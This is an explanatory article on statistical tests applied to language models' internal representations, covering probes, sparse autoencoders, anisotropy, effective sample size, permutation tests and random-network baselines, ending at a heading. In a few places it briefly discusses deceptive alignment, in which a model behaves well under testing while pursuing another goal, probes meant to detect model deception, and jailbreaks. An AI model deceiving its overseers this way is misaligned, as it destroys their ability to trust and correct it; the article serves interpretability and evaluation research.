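# Statistical tests on the internal representations of AI models as evidence about the models

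## What is measured, and what benchmark scores leave out

A language model converts text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), transforms them many times, and converts the result back into text. The vector that a model, or one layer of it, assigns to an input is called a *representation*. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can save copies of its representations as it runs. Researchers run statistical tests on these copies, or compute geometric summaries of them, to learn things about the model that its answers alone may not show.

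The practice dates back to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, to trace the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. Between roughly 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued what kinds of grammatical information they could recover from a network's layers. More recently, the motive has often been safety. Developers want to know whether a system is honest, or whether it will behave in use as it did in testing, and they hope to find part of the answer in its internal vectors.

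### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Before any further computation, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its *token embedding*. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examines a version of GPT-2 in which each embedding has 768 numbers. The embeddings form a table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million numbers. The token "bank" gets the same row in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

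Context comes in afterwards, in the layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (the transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models). Let h be the vector at one position in the text. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to it:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

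h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, which is how "river" can affect the vector for "bank". The feedforward step works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

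An *activation* is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. A ten-token sentence has ten such vectors after every layer, so a researcher who wants a single vector for the sentence must pick one or average several. The term "embedding" is also ambiguous. Many software services return an "embedding" of a whole passage, but Robinson and colleagues point out that this comes from partway through the computation and is not the same as a token embedding.

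### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The 768 numbers have no labels. Nobody designed the 212th, for example, to represent anything, and it usually doesn't represent anything a person could name.

A *linear probe* is a simple linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. The usual version is logistic regression, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as the simplest approach if concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Say the property is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects true and false statements, runs them through the model, and saves the activation h at the last token of each. Fitting the probe means finding weights w and an offset b such that

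probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. What counts is accuracy on statements that played no part in the fitting. High accuracy shows that a linear formula can recover the property from the activations. Whether the model itself makes any use of that information is another matter, since probing is a correlational method, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses.

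A probe needs labelled examples and a property chosen beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* needs neither. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero.

A sparse autoencoder's training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many terms at once. Each direction d is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and the number a in front of it is how strongly that feature is active on the input. One list of features for Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 entries. Another language model typically writes a short label for each feature, such as "Historical date and time period formatting", after processing examples of text on which the feature is active. The label is a hypothesis about the feature and can be wrong.

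### A hypothesis test on one probe

Suppose the probe for true statements classifies 100 new statements, each as likely to be true as false, and gets 60 right. Is that evidence that it does better than chance?

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a researcher uses a test to try to reject, usually that some structure or difference is absent. Here, the claim is that the probe does no better than a coin toss, with a 50% chance of being right on each statement. The *test statistic* is the single number the test depends on, here the number of correct answers, 60. The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.028, the probability that a fair coin comes up heads 60 or more times in 100 tosses. Many researchers use a cut-off of 0.05, which they are supposed to choose before they see the data. Since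 0.028 is lower, this researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

A false positive (a "type I error") is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The cut-off keeps the chance of this at 5% or less. A false negative (a "type II error") is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size exists. With 100 statements, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the probe gets at least 59 right. A probe whose true accuracy is 60% reaches that count about 62% of the time, so the test's power is about 62%. For a probe with a true accuracy of 55%, power is only about 24%. Testing on 400 statements would raise the power for the 60% probe to about 99%.

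Judging how good the probe is requires the *effect size*, meaning how large a difference or relation is, as opposed to how surely it is not zero. This probe's accuracy is 10 percentage points above chance. A second probe that gets 5,100 right out of 10,000 would have a slightly lower p-value, about 0.023, but it would be only one point above chance and close to useless. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list treating a statistically significant result as a large effect among 25 common misreadings. In a large study, even very minor effects can be statistically significant. This matters a good deal in work on representations, because activations are easy to collect and samples of many thousands are easy to get. A confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, makes the difference between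 the two probes visible. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% accuracy for the first probe and from about 50% to 52% for the second.

Two other misreadings on that list are very common. A p-value of 0.028 does not mean there is a 2.8% chance that the probe is guessing. The calculation assumes the probe is guessing, so the result can't be the probability of that assumption. A large p-value is also not evidence that there is no effect, because the test may have lacked the power to detect one.

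Greenland and colleagues also point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not only the null hypothesis. If 20 of the 100 "fresh" statements were near-copies of ones the researcher used to fit the probe, or if the researcher tried every layer and reported only the best, the p-value may be tiny for reasons unrelated to truth or falsehood.

### What a benchmark score covers

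A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's outputs, and the result is usually a single average. The obvious objection is that the test set is small compared with the *input space*, the set of all inputs a model could receive. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens and about 10^4814 of 1,024 tokens, the most it can process at once. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) doubts, for a similar reason, that an exhaustive test set is possible.

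The size of the input space is a weak argument on its own, though. Nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, and a modest random sample can accurately estimate a rate in a population of any size, which is why opinion polls work. But it can't rule out rare events. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if a model has no failures on 10,000 benchmark items, its failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events in a trial do not show that a treatment is free of that harm.

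Whether a 0.03% failure rate is low depends on how many queries the model handles. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.03% on a billion queries is 300,000 failures. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the benchmark's. People who write jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) look for inputs that make the model fail, and some that work are nonsense text that no benchmark author would think to include.

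Behavioural testing can provide more information than a pass mark. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, even when the sampled answer was harmless. They then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but it does not require examining the model's activations.

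Activations are also limited by sampling, because they exist only for inputs that somebody has run. A test on the activations from 10,000 prompts still covers only those prompts. Token embeddings are the exception, since a researcher can examine all 50,257 of them. The better reason to examine a model's internal representations is that benchmark scores leave out information even about the items in the benchmark.

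Some of that loss comes from averaging. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, one model scored 54% overall, but its scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* and propose a finer breakdown using sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, they average the model's scores over all items, weighting each item by how strongly the feature is active on it. If a feature has strengths 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three items, and the model gets only the first wrong, plain accuracy is 67%, but the score for that feature is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%.

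The same features can also reveal gaps in the benchmarks. Across ten common benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues found 314 features of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1% of the total, with essentially no activity on any item. Some had labels about legal and regulatory compliance, and others concerned an assistant telling a user what it can and cannot do, both of which someone might plausibly want tested. Bohacek and colleagues note that the method cannot find a gap in a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature, and that a low score may only mean that the feature is active on the hardest items. The benchmark's own scoring is still needed to measure competence, because a feature can be active on a topic that the model handles badly.

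A benchmark also needs a metric chosen in advance, which works when people know what they are worried about. Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023) argue in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels* that the ideal comparison of two models would identify exactly the inputs on which they differ, without anyone first defining the difference. They built a test on representations that flags individual documents in this way. The flags identify which documents to examine, which is often the harder part, but they don't show that either model is wrong about those documents.

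Sometimes a model's outputs look fine and the worry is about what produced them. Barez and colleagues give deceptive alignment as the main example, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while it pursues some other goal. More benchmark items of the same kind may not help much in this case, since an honest model and a deceptive one could give the same answers to all of them.

### Structure, difference and property

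Results from tests on representations get used to support three sorts of claim, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *structure claim* is about the vectors alone, for example that they form clusters or vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Robinson and colleagues make such a claim when they report that the token embeddings of four language models do not lie on a smooth surface. In their test, rejecting smoothness is evidence of an irregularity near a particular token, but they say that failing to reject it is uninformative.

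A *difference claim* compares two collections of vectors. They may come from two sets of inputs to one model, such as true and false statements, or from two models on the same inputs, as in the work of Duderstadt and colleagues. The null hypothesis is that there is no difference. A good test can reject it convincingly, but this doesn't establish what the difference consists of. If the true statements happened to be longer than the false ones, the activations might differ because of length.

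A *property claim* is a claim about the system, such as that it knows a statement is false or that it is deceptive. No test statistic measures these properties directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, counts this gap among the main ways research on model internals goes wrong. In its example, a researcher shows that a linear probe can recover a concept and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. But probes can recover information even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

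A probe might separate prompts telling a model to lie from prompts telling it to be honest with 95% accuracy and a very small p-value. This would be strong evidence that the model's internal representations differ between those two sets of prompts. To claim that the probe's score shows when the model is deceiving someone, a researcher would also need evidence that the probe responds to deception rather than to the wording of the instruction, and that it works when nobody has told the model to lie. Some detectors have failed when the model had no such instruction. Running ten times as many prompts of the same kind would shrink the p-value without supplying either piece of evidence.

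## Choosing the inputs and the vectors to measure

Before running a test, a researcher has to decide which inputs to give the model, which of the resulting vectors to keep and how to compare them. These choices can change the result completely, and often there is no single right answer.

### Inputs

A test that uses the whole vocabulary as its inputs has no sampling error. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examines the embedding tables of six existing models, with vocabularies of 49,152 to 262,144 tokens, before proposing to build token embeddings from the bytes that spell each token. But counting every token once gives rare fragments the same weight as "the", and results about embedding tables may not hold for activations.

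Benchmark items come with labels and scores, so a researcher can check whether a pattern in the activations is correlated with wrong answers. Items in the same benchmark also tend to share a format. If all the medical questions are multiple choice and all the legal ones are essays, a test that separates them may be detecting the difference in format rather than in subject.

Sampled user traffic is the natural choice of inputs for claims about a model in use. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a basic requirement of safety testing is that the test inputs represent those the model will get after release. But outside researchers rarely have access to user traffic, it has no labels, and the behaviour of interest may be very rare in it.

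Generated prompts avoid these problems. A researcher can produce thousands of them and vary one thing at a time, for example by asking the same question with and without an instruction to lie. But the prompts may all reflect the habits of whoever or whatever wrote them, and they are a poor guide to how often something happens in real use. Kaur points out that a model's rate of harmful outputs also depends on how the testers elicited and scored those outputs.

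Many studies use published text. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Every passage was 100 words long, started at the beginning of a sentence and stayed within one document. Fixing the length is sensible because position in the text can have a large effect on activations.

### Which token and which layer

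A common way to get one vector for a text is to keep only the last token's activation. Because attention can't draw on later positions, only this activation can reflect the whole text. However, it also reflects which token comes last, and the model uses it to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the property of interest.

Averaging over all tokens smooths out such accidents, but it dilutes anything that shows up at only one token. Outliers can also distort the average. In most language models examined, a few tokens, usually including the first in the text, have *massive activations*, meaning that a few of their coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 times the typical size at the first token and ordinary at the other 99. Its average is still about 11 times the typical size, and almost all of that comes from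 a token with little or no information about the text. Leaving out the first token mostly fixes this, although punctuation marks can have massive activations too.

Another option is to run the studied model's answers through a separate encoder, a model trained to give similar vectors to similar texts. This requires only the answers, so it works even when the studied model's weights are secret. But the vectors then describe the answers rather than the studied model's internal representations. If the vectors differ between two studied models, that is evidence that the models write different things.

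Choosing a layer is also difficult. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that massive activations occur only in intermediate layers. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at the seventh layer, and the last two layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. A handful of tokens could therefore cause a large change in the shape of the data between the sixth and eighth layers. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one needs to correct for the number of layers tried.

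A researcher also cannot make one list of troublesome coordinates and reuse it across models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. No two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates.

### Distance and anisotropy

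The two usual ways to compare vectors u and v are Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, and cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, which is useful when differences in length would distort the comparison. They often do for token embeddings, whose length tends to vary with how common the token is. If all the vectors have the same length, cosine similarity and the dot product rank pairs identically.

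A single large coordinate can largely determine a cosine similarity. For example, the vectors u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, but removing the first coordinate from both changes it to −1.

Something very similar happens in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021) measured how much each of a model's 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In two layers of the model XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

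A large constant raises every similarity, which might be harmless if the ranking of pairs still depended on the other 767 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel checked by deleting the top coordinate and computing the similarities again. In the eleventh layer of BERT, another language model, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so which pairs of tokens looked alike had depended almost entirely on one number out of 768. Using Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

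This crowding of vectors into similar directions is called *anisotropy*. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors, which would be near zero if the directions were evenly spread. The average was 0.98 in one layer of XLNet.

There are three standard corrections. *Centring* subtracts the mean vector μ from every vector. *Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Whitening* goes further and removes the correlations between coordinates:

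x′ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. After whitening, Σ is the identity matrix (*Compression Hacking*, 2025), so the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Centring is often enough for token embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes it as essential, because without it related and unrelated tokens all look similar. It matters most for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose mean embedding is around a hundred times longer than those of the other five models. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distance, since subtracting μ from both vectors leaves their difference the same. Standardising helps with both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity.

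Whitening is riskier because it stretches directions with hardly any variation, which may be mostly noise, until they count as much as the rest. It also requires a lot of data. With 768 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries to estimate, and whitening is impossible with 768 vectors or fewer. With any correction, the two groups being compared should share the same μ. Centring each group on its own mean would erase any difference between their means, which may be what the test is meant to detect.

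The dominant coordinates can ruin a similarity measure and still be useful to the model. Macocco and colleagues found between 4 and 38 coordinates in each model's last layer that were extreme on at least half of all inputs. Setting them to zero cut Pythia-12B's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. In most of the models, these coordinates favour common words such as "the", which is a reasonable default guess. Zeroing them barely affected two of the eight models. Timkey and van Schijndel, working with older models, had found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate a model's behaviour to the same degree.

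### Where anisotropy comes from

For token embeddings there is now a fairly convincing answer. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace the problem to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights in training. Let h be the model's final activation and pᵢ the probability it gives to token i. The gradient, which determines how training changes that token's embedding, is

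gᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ)h for the correct next token, and gᵢ = pᵢh for every other token.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, these gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the mean of the embeddings unchanged. But Adam divides each token's update by a measure of the recent size of that token's gradients. This scales up the updates for rare tokens, which have small gradients, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean drifts away from zero.

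Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by training models with a modified Adam that uses the same divisor for every token. In a 760-million-parameter model, a score for how evenly the embeddings spread out rose from 0.28 to 0.94, where 1 is perfectly even. The length of the mean embedding fell from 73% of the average embedding's length to 1%, and the correlation between the embeddings' similarities and human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.58. This is strong evidence that the change in divisor caused these differences, because the models differed only in this part of the training algorithm and each of these results is an average over three runs.

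The cause of anisotropy is less clear for activations. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in models of images and audio as well as text, so the statistics of language can't be the whole explanation. The paper argues that the attention step produces anisotropy when training causes attention to concentrate sharply on a few positions. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) instead emphasise word frequency and early training in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They took the main directions in which activations varied early in training and found that, in most of the ten models they tested, gradients were unusually strong along those directions, often by a factor of ten or more.

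That supports their account but doesn't prove it. Each comparison used only 20 random sets of other directions, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Strong gradients along the dominant directions also don't show that word frequency produced them.

Anisotropy is not a sign that a model is broken. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that highly anisotropic representations do not necessarily hurt performance on supervised tasks such as probing.

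### Tokens from one document are not independent

Most standard tests assume independent observations. Activations at different tokens of one document are not independent, because the tokens share a topic and style, and because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The fiftieth token of an article about bridges therefore adds much less new information than the first token of an article about something else.

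Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they have a simple correction. Let n be the total number of tokens, m the number from each document and r the correlation between two tokens of the same document. Correlation raises the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, so the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 100 documents have 50 tokens each, and the measurements within a document have a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 tokens are worth about 463 independent observations (5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2)).

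The true standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is about 3.3 (√10.8) times the one a naive calculation gives. A difference with a naive p-value of 0.001 would therefore have a correct p-value of about 0.32.

Collecting more tokens from the same documents barely increases the effective sample size. Going from 50 to 500 tokens per document raises it only from 463 to 496, and it can never exceed 500, however long the documents are. Taking 25 tokens from each of 200 documents keeps the total at 5,000 tokens but raises the effective sample size to about 862.

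The value of 0.2 is an illustration. A researcher has to estimate r from the data, and it can differ between layers and between coordinates. For benchmarks with groups of related questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the correlations present within each group instead of assuming a single r. If the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. Researchers can also keep one vector per document or, in a permutation test, shuffle whole documents instead of tokens. Prompts generated from the same template can also be correlated, so 5,000 prompts from 20 templates may provide little more information than 20 observations.

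### Do the inputs cover the model's internal states?

Software engineers measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. In 2017, the DeepXplore system applied this idea to neural networks. Its *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons (single coordinates inside a layer) whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Later versions split the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into intervals and count the intervals that the tests reach, or count the neurons whose activations fall outside that range during testing. *Surprise adequacy*, another early measure, is how much the activations on a test input differ from those on the training data.

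The analogy with software is loose. Activating a neuron once does not test it in combination with others, and even 100 neurons that are either on or off have about 10^30 combinations. Researchers also developed these measures mainly on image classifiers.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, Llama 2 and T5. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either texts with small changes that made the model fail or texts with similar changes that did no harm. If coverage tracks failures, the texts that made the model fail should raise it more. They did, but by only 0.32% on average. In models of Llama's type, for example, the share of neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the failures and by 21.6 with the harmless changes. That difference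 is statistically significant (p = 0.020) but of almost no practical use.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues built test sets with a known order of diversity, and the coverage measures reproduced that order in 44 of 56 cases. Some measures also reached their maximum. At the lowest threshold, the original texts already activated 100% of BERT's neurons, so further tests could not raise coverage.

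Coverage can also guide the search for new test inputs. Ren and colleagues randomly altered 1,000 texts, for instance by swapping in synonyms, to make 10,000 new inputs, of which 1,589 made the model fail. When they kept building on altered texts that raised any of three coverage measures, the number of failures rose 29%, to 2,045. Using plain neuron coverage alone produced 1,604, and chance could easily account for the extra 15. Higher coverage went along with more failures, but the increase was clear only for the measures of activations outside the training range, and it was largest when all three measures were used together. Since all 10,000 inputs come from the same 1,000 texts, they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent trials would.

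These results also depend on the choice of vector. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text before measuring coverage, so a neuron that is highly active on one word in a hundred may count as inactive. Bohacek and colleagues searched for sparse autoencoder features that no benchmark item activates, which also measures coverage, but of learned features instead of neurons. Because these features have labels, a gap gives a researcher some idea of what inputs to add.

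## Choosing what a result is compared with

A score from an analysis of a model's representations means little until the researcher knows what the same analysis returns when the structure of interest is absent. For example, a linear probe might sort film reviews into positive and negative with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the same kind of probe gets 65% on a network with random weights, training accounts for only about five points of the result.

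### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* gets its comparison scores by shuffling the data. For the film reviews, the steps are:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each review's vector gets the label of a random review. Leave the vectors alone.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including fitting the probe and choosing its settings, and record the new score.
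4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled scores. Count how many are at least as large as the real one, and call this number b.

The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

With 999 shuffles, of which 11 score at least as well as the real labels, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

If the labels have no relation to the vectors, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores (the K shuffled scores and the real one). It ranks first with probability 1/(K + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can produce. With 20 shuffles that is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real score must be higher than all 20 shuffled scores for the p-value to fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05. More shuffles allow smaller p-values but add no data.

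The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling. Many researchers leave it out and use b/K, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) worked out the consequences in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, b/K rejects the null hypothesis whenever b is 0 or 1. When the null hypothesis is true, this happens 2/21 of the time, or 9.5% instead of 5%. The problem is much worse with many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and none has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of exactly zero, which will still be zero after any correction for multiple testing. A search through 30,000 sparse autoencoder features would have the same problem.

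The test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the labels does not change how probable any pattern in the data is. As Hemerik and Goeman explain in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the set of allowed shuffles must include leaving the labels alone, the reverse of every shuffle in the set, and the result of doing any two of them in a row. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes half its members from each old group. This set breaks those rules, for example by leaving out the real labelling, and the test then produces too many false positives.

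Exchangeability often fails because prompts come in clusters. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 true statements from three templates and 1,000 false ones from another three. If activations differ at all between templates, shuffling the 2,000 labels one by one will give a tiny p-value, even if the activations don't depend on truth. The researcher should instead keep the same label for all statements from a template when shuffling, as with tokens from one document. But there are only 20 ways to label three of the six templates "true", and swapping "true" and "false" throughout gives a probe the same accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

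Clusters can also inflate the real score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations saved while a model reasoned in writing towards an answer. They labelled each activation by whether the model answered correctly after they copied it into a run where it had to answer immediately. They report an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, they tested each probe only on questions that were not in its training data. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well by identifying which question an activation came from. Shuffling individual labels would not have revealed this problem, because it also breaks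 the link between questions and labels.

### The available comparisons

A small p-value from shuffled labels shows that the vectors are somehow related to the labels. Such a relation is often easy to find in text. Reviews containing "dreadful" tend to be negative, for example, and nearly any vector computed from the words will reflect that. Stronger claims need comparisons that remove one kind of structure and keep the rest.

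| Comparison | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which vector | Do the vectors have any relation to the labels? |
| Control task | The labels: each word gets a random one and keeps it | Could the probe have memorised an answer for each word? |
| Random rotation | The axes of the vectors | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? |
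| Randomized blocks | All the layers, but not the token embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Wholly random network | All the weights | Does the result depend on training? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | How long the model has trained | When in training did the structure appear? |
| Text only, or static word vectors | The language model, in favour of word counts or one fixed vector per word | Does the result need a language model? |

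The wrong comparison can make a test useless. Rotating a model's representations preserves every distance and angle, so a linear probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights makes the same predictions with or without the rotation. Every rotated score would equal the real one, and the p-value would be 1 however good the probe was. Rotation is a sensible comparison for a claim about a single neuron, though. If one neuron tracks sentiment much better than any coordinate does after a random rotation, that neuron's axis is special.

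Researchers can compare a probe's accuracy with the model's ability at different checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. If a probe for arithmetic already reaches its final accuracy at a checkpoint where the model still can't add, the probe is probably not measuring the ability to add.

### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn things that the network it reads from did not. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe learns this way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In the real task, the probe labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a verb. The probe had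 to memorise each word's label because grammar could not help predict it.

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task, tagging parts of speech, and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two look equally good on the real task, but the second could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

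Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to recover from that layer.

That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. The random label depends only on the word, so the control task is easier when the representation makes words easy to identify, and the score doesn't measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example, using a probe that works by giving the model a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although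 another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's score, but it doesn't show that the representation lacks the property.

For numerical targets, researchers can compare errors instead. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the targets of their geographical probes 10 times and calculated

error reduction = 1 − (real error / average error with shuffled targets)

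If a probe misses by 500 km on average, and by 2,000 km after shuffling, the error reduction is 0.75. This is an effect size rather than a test. A permutation test with 10 shuffles could not give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with an analysis that should find nothing. A copy of BERT with completely random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis looked for sentiment in the activations averaged over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe did better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after a standard correction for running many tests at once.

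A larger experiment in the same paper, on 1,000 sentences, had a more worrying result. It compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies, using the random copies' scores in the p-value formula in place of the shuffled scores. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

Sentiment can be predicted from a random network because, even with random weights, the network gives each word its own fixed vector. The average over a sentence is then something like a scrambled word count, and word counts predict the sentiment of film reviews quite well. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test on a larger sample might have detected it.

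Parts of speech gave a milder version of the same result. With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random copies.

The third experiment concerns a well-known claim about "world models". In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the analysis on Pythia-160m, a small model, and compares the result with those from 100 copies that have random layers but keep the trained token embeddings. The score is R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position.

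The embeddings alone, before the model had done any computation, gave an R² of about 0.45. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's layers did a little better than the random ones, and by the last layers the trained model's score was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies' average.

The difference of 25 standard deviations mostly reflects how similarly the 100 random copies scored, so it is not an effect size. The p-value can't go below 1/101 unless one assumes that the random scores follow a particular curve far beyond the range of the data. Random layers also damage the information in the embeddings, so a layer that passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 and easily beat the random copies. To show that the trained layers add geographical information, a researcher has to compare them with the embeddings' score of 0.45 as well as the random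 copies' score of 0.38.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

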